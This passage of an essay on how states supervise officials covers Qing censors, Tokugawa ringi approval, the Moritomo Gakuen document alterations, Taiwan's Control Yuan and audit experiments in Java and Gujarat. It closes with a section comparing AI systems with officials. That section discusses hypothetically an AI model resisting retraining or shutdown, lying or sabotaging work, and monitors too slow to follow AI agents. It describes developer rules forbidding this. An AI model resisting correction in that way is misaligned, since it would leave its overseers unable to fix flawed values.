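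Ma and Rubin support their model mainly with historical examples, which do not show whether emperors reasoned this way. The Yongzheng emperor is hard to fit to the model because he worked hard to find out what his officials were doing and also paid them better. The later decline of his reforms fits more easily, but inflation could explain much of it. Both theories help explain why the government tolerated fees it could have prosecuted. If nearly every magistrate needed some illegal income to run his office, the emperor could not dismiss them all, and a censor who accused one of them was singling him out.

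### Heshen

The Qianlong emperor (r. 1735–1796) noticed Heshen, a young Manchu guardsman, in the mid-1770s. In 1776 Heshen joined the Grand Council, a small group of ministers that by then handled most of the emperor's secret correspondence. He sold his influence and protected officials who paid him. Some details are uncertain because many of the stories about him date from after his disgrace, when it was convenient to blame him for what the emperor had allowed.

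In 1782 the censor Qian Feng accused Guotai, the governor of Shandong and an ally of Heshen, of emptying the provincial treasuries. The emperor sent Heshen and another minister to investigate, and let Qian go with them. Heshen reportedly warned Guotai, who borrowed silver from merchants to fill the gap. Heshen had a few dozen packets of silver checked, found nothing missing and left. Qian had the treasury sealed, and the next day he noticed that much of the silver was not in the standard official ingots. He announced that merchants could collect anything they had lent, and they soon emptied the vault. The emperor ordered Guotai to kill himself. The ordinary rule would have kept Qian away from the investigation, and the borrowed silver might then have passed inspection.

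In 1786 the censor Cao Xibao attacked Heshen indirectly by accusing his steward, Liu Quan, of having a house and carriages far above his station. Cao showed his draft to a friend, who warned Heshen, and Liu got rid of the evidence. When officers took Cao to see the house, they found nothing improper. The emperor reprimanded Cao, suspecting that his real target was Heshen.

Four years later another official, Yin Zhuangtu, criticised the practice of letting governors pay large fines in place of other punishments. He said it encouraged them to extort money from their subordinates and left the provincial treasuries short. Heshen helped to manage the fines, and much of the money went to the imperial household, so the emperor was benefiting from his officials' misconduct. The emperor told Yin to prove his claim and sent him on a tour of treasuries with Qingcheng, an official who reportedly feasted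 with the local authorities until the vaults had been filled. They found no shortages. Yin's judges recommended death for slander, but the emperor only demoted him.

Heshen also got around the secrecy of palace memorials by making officials send the Grand Council a copy of whatever they wrote to the emperor. A century earlier, Guo Xiu had accused Mingzhu of screening censors' memorials in much the same way. Mingzhu's descendants, still among the richest Manchu families, feuded with Heshen's family and lost their property after facing legal charges.

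The Qianlong emperor abdicated in 1796 but kept control of the government until he died on 7 February 1799. Within days, officials including the supervising secretary Wang Niansun impeached Heshen. The Jiaqing emperor, Qianlong's son, had Heshen arrested and forced him to kill himself on 22 February. The emperor banned the extra copies but decided not to pursue the many officials who had dealt with Heshen. Hong Liangji, a court scholar, wrote a letter insisting that they deserved punishment too. The emperor exiled him to the far north-west, then pardoned him within months.

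## Circulated approval in Japan

The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled Japan from 1603 to 1868, also set officials to watch other officials. About ten inspectors, called *metsuke*, looked for corruption and inefficiency in the shogun's administration, helped by some 150 lower-ranking investigators. SamuraiWiki's *Metsuke* notes that the inspectors worked under the junior councillors but could report directly to the senior councillors or the shogun, and that they voted on new members. When the shogun sent an official inspection party to a lord's domain, he might also send secret inspectors. According to SamuraiWiki's *Kakushi metsuke*, they looked around on their own while the domain's officials showed the official party what they wanted it to see. Honma Shuhei (本間修平), in *江戸幕府目付の評定番について*, describes the post of *metsuke* as a gateway to higher office, such as the governorship of Nagasaki. Like Han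 inspectors, *metsuke* therefore had reason to work hard but also to avoid offending future colleagues.

An inspector on duty at the high court in Edo also put out and took in the petition box that the shogun Yoshimune introduced in 1721. Yoshimune opened the box himself, so commoners could petition him directly, but he had unsigned petitions burned. A doctor's petition led to a free hospital for the poor. Some lords set up their own boxes. Roberts (1998), in *Voices of dissatisfaction and change*, quotes a 1759 letter in which a villager named Kihei told the lord of Tosa that his officials were embezzling public money and that samurai children were wrecking crops for fun.

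### How old is the ringi?

Inspectors and petitions mostly revealed abuses after they had happened. Japanese offices are known for *ringi*, in which a junior employee's written proposal circulates upward and everyone concerned stamps it before anyone acts on it. Each person uses a seal, a small carved stamp that prints the owner's name in red.

The Seventeen-Article Constitution of 604, to which popular accounts sometimes trace the practice, praised harmony and advised against deciding important matters alone. That advice contains nothing about juniors drafting papers or officials stamping them. The word *ringi* has more to do with rank than with harmony. Tanaka Mamoru (田中守) explains in *りん議制の再検討* that it means respectfully asking a superior's opinion.

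The evidence is better for the Tokugawa period. In the early 1890s, scholars interviewed former officials of the shogunate, and Konishi Tokuo (小西德應) uses their answers in *日本におけるセクショナリズムと稟議制の源流*. A former *metsuke* (inspector) said that nobody could put up even a pillar without the inspectors' seals. A subordinate prepared the papers, and the inspector on duty passed them round. Getting all ten seals took a long time. The juniors, who were less busy, sealed first, and the seniors sealed last. The inspectors usually stamped routine papers without checking them, though a conscientious one might send a paper back for another look. If an inspector disagreed after others had sealed, he attached a slip with his reasons and showed it to them all. Subordinates then went back and forth until the inspectors agreed. He said that in the last years of the shogunate they were too busy for this.

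He was remembering events from more than twenty years earlier, but surviving papers support his account of the slips. Ota Naohiro (太田尚宏), in *幕府の事務文書と記録*, notes that the shogunate's documents picked up several kinds of slip along their route. The shogunate also paid out no money without the seal of a finance auditor, who ranked below the finance commissioners but answered to the senior councillors. According to a note in the published interviews, the auditors came to flatter the commissioners and ended up as their assistants.

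Most specialists in public administration look for the origins of the modern system of circulated approval in the ministries of the Meiji period (1868–1912). When Japan introduced cabinet government in 1885, ministers read important papers first and sent instructions down through their bureau chiefs. As government became more complicated, the sections had to make more judgments themselves. Bureau chiefs also changed jobs every few years, while clerks stayed in one office and learned the work. By the mid-1920s, some people in the Home Ministry wanted every paper to go to the bureau chief first thing in the morning, but no chief could read them all.

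Japanese officials have sent papers round for seals since at least the Tokugawa period, while the lowest level of a ministry came to prepare most decisions as modern bureaucracy developed. Konishi attributes both practices to a lasting structure of Japanese society, which he compares to the schools of tea ceremony and flower arranging. His claim is hard to test, and it does not explain why the ministries at first worked more from the top down.

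### From the draft to the last seal

Suppose that around 1960 a bus company asks the Ministry of Transport for a licence to run a new route. A junior official drafts a proposal to grant it. He must first check that the application is complete and meets the rules, so he may catch missing papers or a false figure. He cannot grant the licence himself, but he chooses the facts that everyone after him will see. Japan Intercultural Consulting's *How do the Japanese put in their two cents?* makes the same point about companies, some of which require the whole case to fit on one large sheet of paper.

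Before writing anything, the official often talks privately to the people whose seals he will need. This is called *nemawashi*, a gardening term for preparing a tree's roots before moving it. Someone in the safety section might tell him that the road floods every June, and he can change the route before anyone has committed to a position. In these conversations, people raise objections they would not make in writing or in front of their superiors. But the conversations usually leave no record. If a politician's secretary has telephoned about the licence, later readers will know only if the official mentions it in the document.

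He then sends the document round. The fares section checks the fares, the safety section checks the stops, and the documents section checks the legal wording. Each can find mistakes in its own subject, but because they read the document separately, they may all miss a problem that concerns two of them, such as a fare that covers the costs only if the bus skips a stop the safety section has insisted on. They would probably notice such a problem if they met to discuss the document.

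An official who dislikes the proposal can leave it in a drawer. Japan Intercultural Consulting compares this to the American president's pocket veto, in which a bill fails because he does not sign it. An official who dislikes the proposal but feels obliged to approve it may stamp his seal upside down.

The minister, or someone acting for him, adds the last seal. He is in the best position to notice if the licence conflicts with government policy or with a promise to another company. But he has many papers to approve and may check only that the other seals are there. The file is then stored, so an auditor or a court can later find out who approved the licence.

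In *Transferability of Consensus Decision-Making Practice from a Japanese Multinational Corporation*, Nguyen (2018) divides the formal part of circulated approval into proposal, circulation, approval and record. The Vietnamese subsidiary that Nguyen studied added a completion report. The report lets the approvers compare what happened with what they agreed to, a comparison the ordinary procedure does not require.

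### Fifteen seals

The best-known critic of ringi was Tsuji Kiyoaki, whom Agata, Shiroyama and Inatsugu call one of the most important founders of the study of public administration in Japan. Ito Yohei (伊藤陽平) summarises his argument in *行政改革と稟議制の変容*. Tsuji, writing in the 1960s, started from three features of ringi: somebody without authority to decide wrote the proposal, the offices concerned considered it one after another without meeting, and only the head of the ministry could approve it. He concluded that ringi caused delay, spread responsibility so thinly that nobody had it, and weakened the leadership of senior officials, who stamped large numbers of papers without reading them, a practice officials called the "blind seal". The one benefit he saw was that people who had taken part in a decision could not easily object to it afterwards.

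Government inspectors at the time found some evidence to support him. Certain permits to use farmland passed through 13 or 14 stages on the way to the bureau chief, received 15 to 19 seals and took 40 days on average.

Requiring more seals can make a check less reliable. Suppose a careful reader has a 30 per cent chance of noticing a particular mistake. Three such readers, working independently, will catch it about two times in three, and fifteen will almost always catch it. But if each of the fifteen skims the document because he knows fourteen others are reading it, and his chance of noticing the mistake drops to 3 per cent, the group will miss it nearly two times in three. Fifteen seals then provide less protection than three, although the document looks safer.

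Inoue Seiichi, a former official of the agriculture ministry, replied in 1981 that Tsuji had described only one kind of decision. Officials also carried urgent papers from desk to desk by hand, and decided some matters by other kinds of document or by word of mouth. They had usually settled a proposal in talks with the other offices before circulating it, so officials sealed it quickly and had little reason to hold it back. If a senior official was away, a deputy could seal for him, or he could see the paper afterwards. Nishio Masaru, another leading scholar of administration, accepted much of this and added that ministries decided the important matters outside the ringi.

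Kitamura Jun (北村純, 2013), in *稟議制論と文書管理*, compares Tsuji's and Inoue's accounts and treats them as descriptions of different periods. Ito develops this idea by comparing ministries' written rules. In the early 1950s most ministries' rules included little about how to speed up approvals, and only the Finance Ministry's provided for most of the methods that Inoue described. Many other ministries adopted these methods over the following decades. Inoue himself allowed that Tsuji might have been right about the past. Written rules do not prove that officials followed them, but the change in the rules makes it likely that both men were describing real practices.

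Inoue's reply deals with delay better than with responsibility. If officials made the real decision at a meeting in March and circulated the document in April, the seals show who approved the document, but not necessarily who made the decision. A minister can truthfully say that everyone below him had already agreed, and the junior who wrote the proposal can say that he wrote what the officials at the meeting wanted.

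### What a seal means

The seal is the same red circle whatever its owner meant by it. The head of the safety section may mean "I agree that we should license this route". The head of the fares section may mean "I do not object, because the fares are within the rules", and have no opinion about the route. A third official may have stamped the paper to confirm that he had seen it. If a bus later goes into a river on the flooded road, the three officials will give an investigator different accounts of what their seals meant.

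Japanese officials recognised the problem, and in 1965 a group of ministry representatives proposed reforms that would have made clear who was responsible for each decision, dated each approval, and separated documents needing approval from those circulated for information. The Tokugawa inspectors' slips were a simpler remedy, since an official who writes down his objection cannot easily claim later that he had agreed or had never read the paper. But a slip is useful only if the official dares to write it and the office keeps it with the document.

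### Deciding at a lower level

Criticism of the seals started well before Tsuji. In 1950 Misawa Hitoshi, an official in the agency that managed the civil service, wrote that government offices collected so many to spread the blame. He wanted senior officials to deal only with unusual cases and leave routine ones to their juniors, under written rules. He also complained about the veteran clerks known as "living dictionaries". They knew all the precedents, taught them to newcomers a little at a time, and found fault with any new method that might make them less necessary.

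As the economy grew, the government had more papers to deal with but wanted to limit the number of officials. In 1959 an advisory council recommended about three stages of approval, and the cabinet agreed to reduce the number of stages. In 1963 a subcommittee of another commission proposed abolishing ringi. Under its proposal, a section chief or someone above him would write each decision and consult whomever he thought necessary. His superior would seal the decision if willing to answer for the result and otherwise pass it further up, so that one identifiable person was responsible. The commission supported the idea in 1964, but the government never adopted it. In 1965 the cabinet chose to improve ringi instead, and ministries gradually gave more decisions to lower officials and sent papers to several offices at once.

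Ito collects the results that ministries reported in the 1960s:

| Decision | Who decided before | Who decided after | Average or typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus and truck licences | Transport minister | Regional transport chiefs | 276 days, then under 100 |
| Use of the industrial standards mark | Trade and industry minister | Regional trade chiefs | About 280 days, then about 120 |
| Destroying unusable narcotics | Head of a bureau | District narcotics office | 3 months, then 1 |
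| Documents of the atomic energy bureau | Not stated | Section chiefs, in 65 per cent of cases | 12 days, then 5 |

These figures were published by the agency promoting the reforms, which had little reason to look for failures. Still, the savings are large, and they came from letting officials closer to the case decide. The same agency had criticised earlier reformers for concentrating on the number of seals. Faster licensing did not necessarily mean better decisions, and the figures do not show whether regional officials made more mistakes or took more bribes than the ministry had.

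### The Moritomo Gakuen documents

The Finance Ministry, which was ahead of other ministries in managing documents in 1952, was responsible for the most serious abuse of documents in recent times. In June 2016 its regional bureau in Osaka sold public land to Moritomo Gakuen, a private school operator, for 134 million yen. An appraisal had put the land at 956 million yen, and officials attributed most of the discount to the cost of removing buried waste. Abe Akie, the wife of Prime Minister Abe Shinzo, was to be honorary principal of the school planned for the site. After the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* reported on the sale in February 2017, the prime minister told parliament he would resign if he or his wife had been involved. Sagawa Nobuhisa, who headed the ministry bureau in charge of state property, said officials had discarded the records of the negotiations.

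However, the approval documents still existed, and the officials who drafted them had been unusually frank. They called the arrangement exceptional, described contacts with politicians' offices, and included a favourable remark about the land that the school's head attributed to Abe Akie. They were giving one buyer special treatment, and presumably wanted everyone who approved it to know why.

From 26 February, officials in Tokyo had the staff in Osaka remove such passages. By April they had altered 14 documents. The approvals predated the changes, so officials now appeared to have approved texts they had never seen. Akagi Toshio, one of the Osaka staff, protested but made changes under orders, and kept a file on what had happened. He became severely depressed and killed himself on 7 March 2018, five days after the *Asahi* reported that someone had altered the documents. The transport ministry,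 whose Osaka aviation office had managed the land, turned out to have an unaltered copy of one of them. On 12 March the Finance Ministry admitted altering the documents.

The ministry's own investigation, published that June, concluded that Sagawa had set the direction. When he saw what the documents contained, he had said that such papers should not leave the ministry and should contain only the minimum. His subordinates took this to mean that they should rewrite the documents. Akagi had written before his death that everything was done on Sagawa's instructions. Nobody had drafted a proposal to falsify the documents and circulated it for approval.

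Prosecutors charged no one, but the ministry disciplined 20 people. It deducted a penalty equivalent to three months' suspension from the retirement pay of Sagawa, who had already resigned from a later post as head of the tax agency. The finance minister, Aso Taro, gave up a year of his ministerial salary but kept his job.

Akagi's widow, Masako, sued the state and Sagawa in 2020. The state released her husband's file in 2021 and accepted her claim that December, which ended that part of the case before Sagawa or anyone else had to testify. The courts rejected her claim against Sagawa himself, on the ground that the state is liable for what officials do in the course of their duties. She also asked for the documents the ministry had given to prosecutors, but the ministry would not confirm that it had any. In January 2025 the Osaka High Court ruled this refusal unlawful, and the government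 did not appeal. The ministry started releasing the papers that April, from a collection of more than 170,000 pages. Gaps in the numbering showed that some records of the negotiations were missing, and the ministry said that officials had probably thrown them away during the dispute in 2017.

The case supports both sides of the argument about ringi. The documents preserved much of how officials had reached the decision, as defenders of the system would expect. The documents also carried many people's approvals, but none of those people had stopped a sale that the Board of Audit later found to rest on insufficient evidence for the discount. The main weakness of the record in Osaka was that the ministry with the most to fear from it also kept it. In Joseon Korea, by contrast, not even the king could read the annals of his reign. The copy in another ministry, Akagi's private file and the papers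 held by prosecutors were valuable because the Finance Ministry could not quietly change them.

### Removing the seals

In July 2018 the government told ministries not to change an approved document without getting new approval. It also sped up the move to electronic approval, which can record who edited a file and when. Such a log makes it harder to alter a document secretly, but it does not show what the drafter chose to leave out, and the Moritomo scandal gave officials a reason to write less down.

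The campaign against seals became popular in 2020, when some employees were travelling to their offices during the pandemic just to stamp papers. That September, Kono Taro, the minister for administrative reform, told ministries to stop requiring seals unless they could justify them. By November the ministries had reviewed 14,992 procedures and planned to keep the requirement in only 83, most of which used officially registered seals. In 2021 parliament amended 48 laws to remove seal requirements.

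The seals that were removed were mainly those that citizens and companies had to put on forms they sent to the government. Removing them saved people trouble, but it did not reduce the number of officials who had to approve a proposal inside a ministry. An office that replaces 15 seals with 15 clicks no longer has to wait for paper to arrive from another building, but it still has to wait for 15 people. An electronic system could also record how long each official had the document open, although an official who knew this could leave it open without reading it.

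## Modern supervisory bodies and experiments on auditing

Japanese ministries in the 1960s could report how many days a licence took before and after a reform, but not whether decisions had become more honest. Older records are even less useful for judging what officials would have done if nobody had been watching. In the last few decades, some governments have let economists choose at random which officials to supervise more closely, which makes it possible to estimate how those officials would have behaved without the extra supervision.

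The censors and the *muhtasib* also have modern successors, which are easier to observe than the originals, although nobody has run an experiment on these successors.

### Taiwan's Control Yuan

Sun Yat-sen, who became the first president of the Chinese republic in 1912, believed that Western legislatures made the executive obey them by using their power to investigate officials. He wanted to give that power to a separate branch of government modelled on the Censorate. The Nationalist government set up this branch, the Control Yuan, in 1931, and took it to Taiwan after losing the civil war in 1949.

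The Control Yuan has 29 seats, and members serve for six years. The president nominates them and the legislature must approve them. They can audit public spending, censure an official by writing to his superior, or impeach him, which sends the case to a disciplinary court. In 2020 they impeached Shih Mu-chin, a former head of the commission that disciplined public officials, over his twenty-year relationship with a businessman involved in a lawsuit. A court fined him, and on appeal a second panel of judges dismissed him from office.

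The president nominates the Control Yuan's members and the legislature confirms them, so either can leave it empty by refusing to act. In late 2004 President Chen Shui-bian submitted his nominees, but the opposition-controlled legislature refused to vote on them, and the Control Yuan had no members from February 2005 until August 2008.

The same thing happened in 2026. In June, President Lai Ching-te named 29 people to replace the members whose terms were about to end. The Taiwan People's Party (TPP), a small opposition party, called the Control Yuan a tool of patronage and promised to reject all the nominees and cut its budget to zero. After one nominee declined, parties across the political spectrum signalled that they would support abolishing the Control Yuan, according to Focus Taiwan's *Cross-party support to abolish Control Yuan grows as nominee withdraws* (2026). Abolition would require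 a constitutional amendment and the votes of half of all eligible voters in a referendum, but the TPP and the larger Kuomintang (KMT) together had the legislative majority needed to reject the nominees. On 29 September they voted down all 27 people still on the list, as Focus Taiwan's *KMT, TPP legislators reject all 27 of Lai's Control Yuan nominees* (2026) reports.

By then the members' terms had ended two months earlier, and the staff were carrying on without them. *KMT and TPP caucuses slam the Control Yuan* (Lin, Chen and Chin, 2026) describes a dispute over what the staff could still do. They had recently fined a government minister for letting her son join a youth camp that her own agency had founded. The opposition accused them of suppressing the case to protect the governing party. The Control Yuan replied that it could not publish such a case until members had formally censured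 the official, and it had no members. The opposition pointed out that it had still frozen the assets of Ko Wen-je, a former TPP chairman. The Control Yuan answered that it did not need members for that, because the law on political donations gave the job to the agency itself.

Even if the staff were right about the law, they could now act against some politicians but not others, and the opposition saw this as bias. Song emperors chose censors themselves so that chief councillors could not. Taiwan's constitution divides the choice between two elected bodies. This makes it harder for one party to take over the Control Yuan, but a dispute between parties can more easily shut most of it down.

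### Pakistan's federal ombudsman

General Zia-ul-Haq, Pakistan's military ruler, wanted to make the country's law and government more Islamic. In 1983 he created a federal ombudsman with the title Wafaqi Mohtasib, after the *muhtasib*. The ombudsman's work is closer to the *mazalim* hearings than to the *muhtasib*'s inspection of markets. Anyone can complain to him free of charge about delay, neglect or unfairness by a federal agency. He can summon officials and demand their files, and he can open an inquiry without a complaint. He cannot investigate defence, foreign affairs or cases already before a court.

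The president appoints the ombudsman for a single four-year term, so he can't win reappointment by going easy on the government. But he can only recommend a remedy, and the agency can ask the president to overturn the recommendation.

In recent years the office has received roughly 200,000 complaints a year, many of them about electricity companies. This volume suggests that people think the ombudsman is useful. It is weaker evidence of how agencies treat everyone else, because a power company may correct a bill when the ombudsman tells it to and still overcharge customers who do not complain.

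### China's National Supervisory Commission

In 2018 China created a National Supervisory Commission, which can investigate anyone who exercises public power, including judges and managers of state companies. It can hold suspects for months without a lawyer before it passes a criminal case to prosecutors. The commission formally answers to the national legislature, but it works as one organisation with the Communist Party's disciplinary body, which answers to the party leadership. Investigators need the leadership's approval to open a case against a senior official. Xiao Zhizhong raised the same problem when he asked whose permission a censor would need to impeach his own chief.

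By the party's own count, disciplinary bodies punished 610,000 people in 2023 and 889,000 in 2024. Corruption can hardly have grown by almost half in a year, so much of the increase must come from how hard investigators looked or what their superiors told them to look for.

*The Elimination of Remonstrance*, a 2025 opinion essay in The Diplomat, argues that discipline has replaced remonstrance. Party rules forbid "improper discussion" of the leadership's decisions, and members can get into trouble even for private remarks. No office has the duty to tell the leader he is wrong.

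The essay's account of the emperors is too favourable. It praises the Yongzheng emperor for promptly investigating a censor's complaint about taxes in 1726, but that same year he sent Xie Jishi to the frontier for accusing a favourite governor. Still, Xie's position differed from that of a party member today, who breaks a rule by criticising the leadership. Xie was doing his job when he made the accusation, and later writers could blame the emperor for punishing him.

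### Auditing village roads in Indonesia

We cannot compare the officials these bodies supervised with similar officials whom nobody supervised. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, created such a comparison in 608 villages on Java, where he tested both police-patrol and fire-alarm oversight. Each village was about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A typical village received about $8,800 from a national programme, more than its ordinary annual budget. An elected team bought the materials, hired the workers and explained its spending at three village meetings. Usually only 30 to 50 people came, most of them local notables.

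Government auditors normally visited about 4 per cent of these projects. Olken picked subdistricts at random, and the 283 study villages in them learned before building started that auditors would definitely come. The auditors would read their findings aloud at an open meeting. The other 325 villages kept the usual chance of an audit.

He also tested two ways of involving ordinary people in randomly chosen villages. In some, his team handed out 300 or 500 invitations to each meeting. Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend without an invitation, so the village head could otherwise invite only his friends. In others, the invitations came with an anonymous comment form, which people put in a sealed box. A member of the research team read out a summary of the comments at the meeting.

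To measure theft, engineers dug ten holes in each finished road and worked out how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken also built four short test roads to find out how much material is lost when nobody steals any. He then subtracted the logarithm of his team's cost estimate from the logarithm of the cost the village had reported. Multiplied by 100, the difference is roughly the percentage of the money that was missing.

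| What Olken changed | Missing without it | Missing with it |
|---|---|---|
| Certain audit | 27.7 | 19.2 |
| Invitations | 25.2 | 23.0 |
| Invitations and comment forms | 25.2 | 22.8 |
| The same, handed out through schools | 25.2 | 17.9 |
| The same, handed out by neighbourhood heads | 25.2 | 27.8 |

The starting figures differ because some villages had both an audit and invitations. A typical village where an audit was not certain built about $76 worth of road for every $100 it reported, while a village that expected the auditors built about $83 worth. Olken's estimates of the improvement range from about 5 to 9 points, depending on the statistical method, and the lowest could be due to chance. An audit cost $335 per village and reduced theft by about $468.

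Villages audited both during and after construction did no better than those audited only afterwards, so the improvement seems to have come from the threat of an audit rather than from any correction by the auditors. A Korean magistrate who heard that an inspector was coming could borrow grain to fill his granary. The Javanese teams had a much longer warning, but it came before they had built anything, so the easiest way to prepare was to build a better road.

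This supports the claim that supervision deters theft, even in a country where many people would have expected the auditors to take bribes. The auditors gave better scores for paperwork in villages where less money was missing, so they were not simply selling good reports. But theft fell by less than a third when the chance of an audit rose twenty-five-fold. Auditors found something wrong in 90 per cent of villages, usually a missing receipt or a skipped procedure, and seldom proof of a crime. If an audit is certain to happen but has only a one in twenty chance of proving a particular theft, the thief has a 5 per cent chance of being caught, and the audit will deter him only if he expects to lose more than twenty times what he steals. Audits worked best where the village head faced an election within two years and so had more to lose.

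The teams also found other ways to profit. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road. The auditors checked receipts and gravel, but not family ties. Some of these relatives may have been good workers, but having many other social connections did not improve people's chances of being hired in the same way.

### What the villagers noticed

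The invitations brought about 15 more people to each meeting, nearly all of them ordinary villagers. They reduced missing wages by 14 to 22 percentage points but had little effect on theft overall. Workers at the meetings could demand money the team owed them personally. But materials made up most of the cost, and stolen gravel cost everyone in the village only a little, so nobody had much reason to object. Complaints therefore work better when an official has seized a farmer's land than when a village's road has been built too thin.

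The comment forms are a rare test of whether a direct channel matters. Schoolchildren took some forms home to their parents, and neighbourhood heads, who belonged to the village government, handed out the rest. Only the forms sent through schools seem to have reduced theft, although this result is less certain than the one for audits. The forms that the neighbourhood heads handed out came back with kinder ratings, even though more money was missing in those villages, apparently because the heads had given them to people who would be polite. The heads could keep out criticism just by choosing who got a form, whereas Mingzhu and Heshen had to read other officials' reports to keep criticism from the Qing emperors.

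The experiment provides little evidence about auditing powerful officials. The central government had no reason to protect a village head on Java, and its auditors did not depend on him for promotion. The experiment also covered only one round of audits. Olken warns that auditors who return to the same villages may begin to collude with them, and suggests rotating auditors.

### Who pays the auditor

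In the Indian state of Gujarat, auditors depended on the factories they audited. From 1996, the most polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for a false report. But each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Companies usually choose and pay their financial auditors too, and AI companies may do the same with outside auditors.

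Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement on 473 plants, most of them textile factories. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid auditors from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) per plant. Plants under the old system paid about 24,000, which was less than an honest audit usually cost.
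3. Engineering colleges measured a random fifth of the auditors' readings again, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, the pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per plant, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also had the colleges check some of the plants that had kept the old system, to see how honest its auditors were. The auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for particles in smoke, but the colleges found that 59 per cent were over it. Nearly three quarters of all the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit. Some auditors had probably not measured anything, since they could make up a reading just under the limit at no cost and without attracting attention.

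Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely passed about 29 per cent of readings. The new system cut that share by about four fifths. Several audit firms in Gujarat worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution under the new one. The same firms became more honest when someone other than the plant being audited chose and paid them, whereas rulers and jurists had long hoped to solve the problem by finding honest men.

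Six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than those under the old one, by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the usual spread between readings. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Part of the estimated difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and limiting their influence lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14.

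The experiment tests the old suspicion that a supervisor will serve whoever appoints and pays him. The Song rules on choosing censors rested on this suspicion, and the Mamluk sultans ignored it when they sold the post of *muhtasib*. The experiment also tests whether a second inspector can keep the first one honest. Both results are encouraging, but the researchers introduced the changes as a package and cannot say how much each contributed. They doubt that some would work alone. For example, a plant could still bribe an auditor it had not chosen if nobody checked his readings. However, reported pollution jumped when pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect.

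For the checks to work, the colleges also had to be honest and the regulator had to want the truth. In the year before the study, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants, so an honest report could have serious consequences. Random checks would not have helped Yang Lian, whose charges against Wei Zhongxian reached an emperor who did not want to act on them. Gujarat later made random assignment part of its regular audit rules.

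### Later studies

Brazil has chosen towns for federal audits by public lottery since 2003. The economists Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan reported in 2018 that towns with an earlier audit had about 8 per cent less corruption than towns being audited for the first time. This supports Olken's finding over a longer period, although the effect is smaller. Avis, Ferraz and Finan attribute most of the reduction to officials' fear of legal punishment, which was rare in the Javanese villages.

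In Puerto Rico, Gustavo Bobonis and two colleagues found that audits published before an election reduced corruption for a while, but later audits found as much corruption in those towns as in others. Voters had used the reports to re-elect capable mayors, who later took bribes when the next audit was far enough away.

More inspections do not always help either. In a separate experiment in Gujarat, the same four researchers had the regulator's own inspectors visit some plants twice as often, with the extra visits chosen at random. Those plants complied only slightly more often. The inspectors already had a good idea which plants were worst and visited them most, so the random visits found fewer serious offenders. Choosing plants at random can therefore waste an experienced inspector's knowledge, even though assigning auditors at random is useful for preventing plants from picking friendly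 ones.

Audits can also discourage good practice. Maria Paula Gerardino, Stephan Litschig and Dina Pomeranz found that after an audit, public agencies in Chile bought less through competitive auctions and more through direct contracts with suppliers. Auctions had more steps for auditors to check, which gave officials more chances to make mistakes.

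## Writers who compare AI systems with officials

The Gujarat auditors became more honest when someone other than the firms they audited paid them, and the audits on Java worked best where the village head faced an election. An AI agent has no salary or elected office to lose, but writers have still compared AI systems with ministers, slaves, soldiers and whole states. They disagree about how far these comparisons hold.

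*The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) explains that the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two principal-agent problems in 2014. In the first, the people who pay for an AI project have to control the people who build it, and ordinary management techniques can help. In the second, the builders have to control the AI, and if it is superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any human, they will need entirely new techniques. Kolt expects difficulties well before AI reaches that level. A bonus may not change how an AI agent goes about its work, a human monitor may be too slow to follow it, and it is unclear how anyone could punish it with a fine or public disgrace.

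These objections apply mainly to methods that relied on officials' ambition and fear. They matter less for the ruler's dependence on others for information, because an emperor who reads only what one office sends him is in much the same position whether that office uses clerks or software.

### Machines that remonstrate

Zhu, Williams and colleagues (2020) used Confucian ethics to argue that robots should sometimes rebuke people. Earlier experiments had suggested that a talking robot's response to rule-breaking can change what people consider acceptable. A robot that politely helps a student cheat, for example, may weaken the rule against cheating. Zhu and colleagues want the robot to object and blame the student, even if this is rude, because the student may then reflect and become a better person. They also propose the ability to rebuke as one criterion for deciding whether a machine is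 a moral agent.

Their argument depends on the robot being right. If robots can shift people's standards, they can also spread a mistaken one, and a company that sells a million identical robots will spread the same mistake through all of them. Emperor Taizong could ask someone else whether Wei Zheng's criticism was right, but a second identical robot would repeat the first one's mistake.

Developers have since published rules on how their models should disagree. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec instruct models to push back politely when a request goes against the user's interests, but to respect the user's final decision. They also forbid models from adopting goals of their own, such as avoiding shutdown. Under the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, a model may raise concerns, suggest an alternative, ask for further authorisation or decline to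 take part, like a conscientious objector. It may not lie, sabotage the work, or resist retraining or shutdown, even if it thinks the people correcting it are wrong.

Under such rules a model could refuse to take part in something, as Wei did when he would not sign the conscription order, but it could not actively resist the people overseeing it, as the Ming censor Zhang Qin did when he bolted a gate against the emperor. Anthropic's main reason for this limit is that training is imperfect and nobody can yet verify a model's values well enough to trust it to decide when to resist. A model with bad values might be as confident as one with good values, and its resistance would keep people from correcting those values.

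The rules leave an AI critic much more dependent on its principal than any censor was. Song emperors chose their critics, but a developer also shapes its model's character. If customers dislike objections, the developer can train the next model to make fewer of them, and users may never notice. A published specification helps a little, because outsiders can compare it with what the model does. A listener also learns less from a model's objection than from one made by a person with something to lose. The postmaster of Khurasan risked his life to report a revolt, which gave the caliph good reason to take his letter seriously.

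### States as superintelligence

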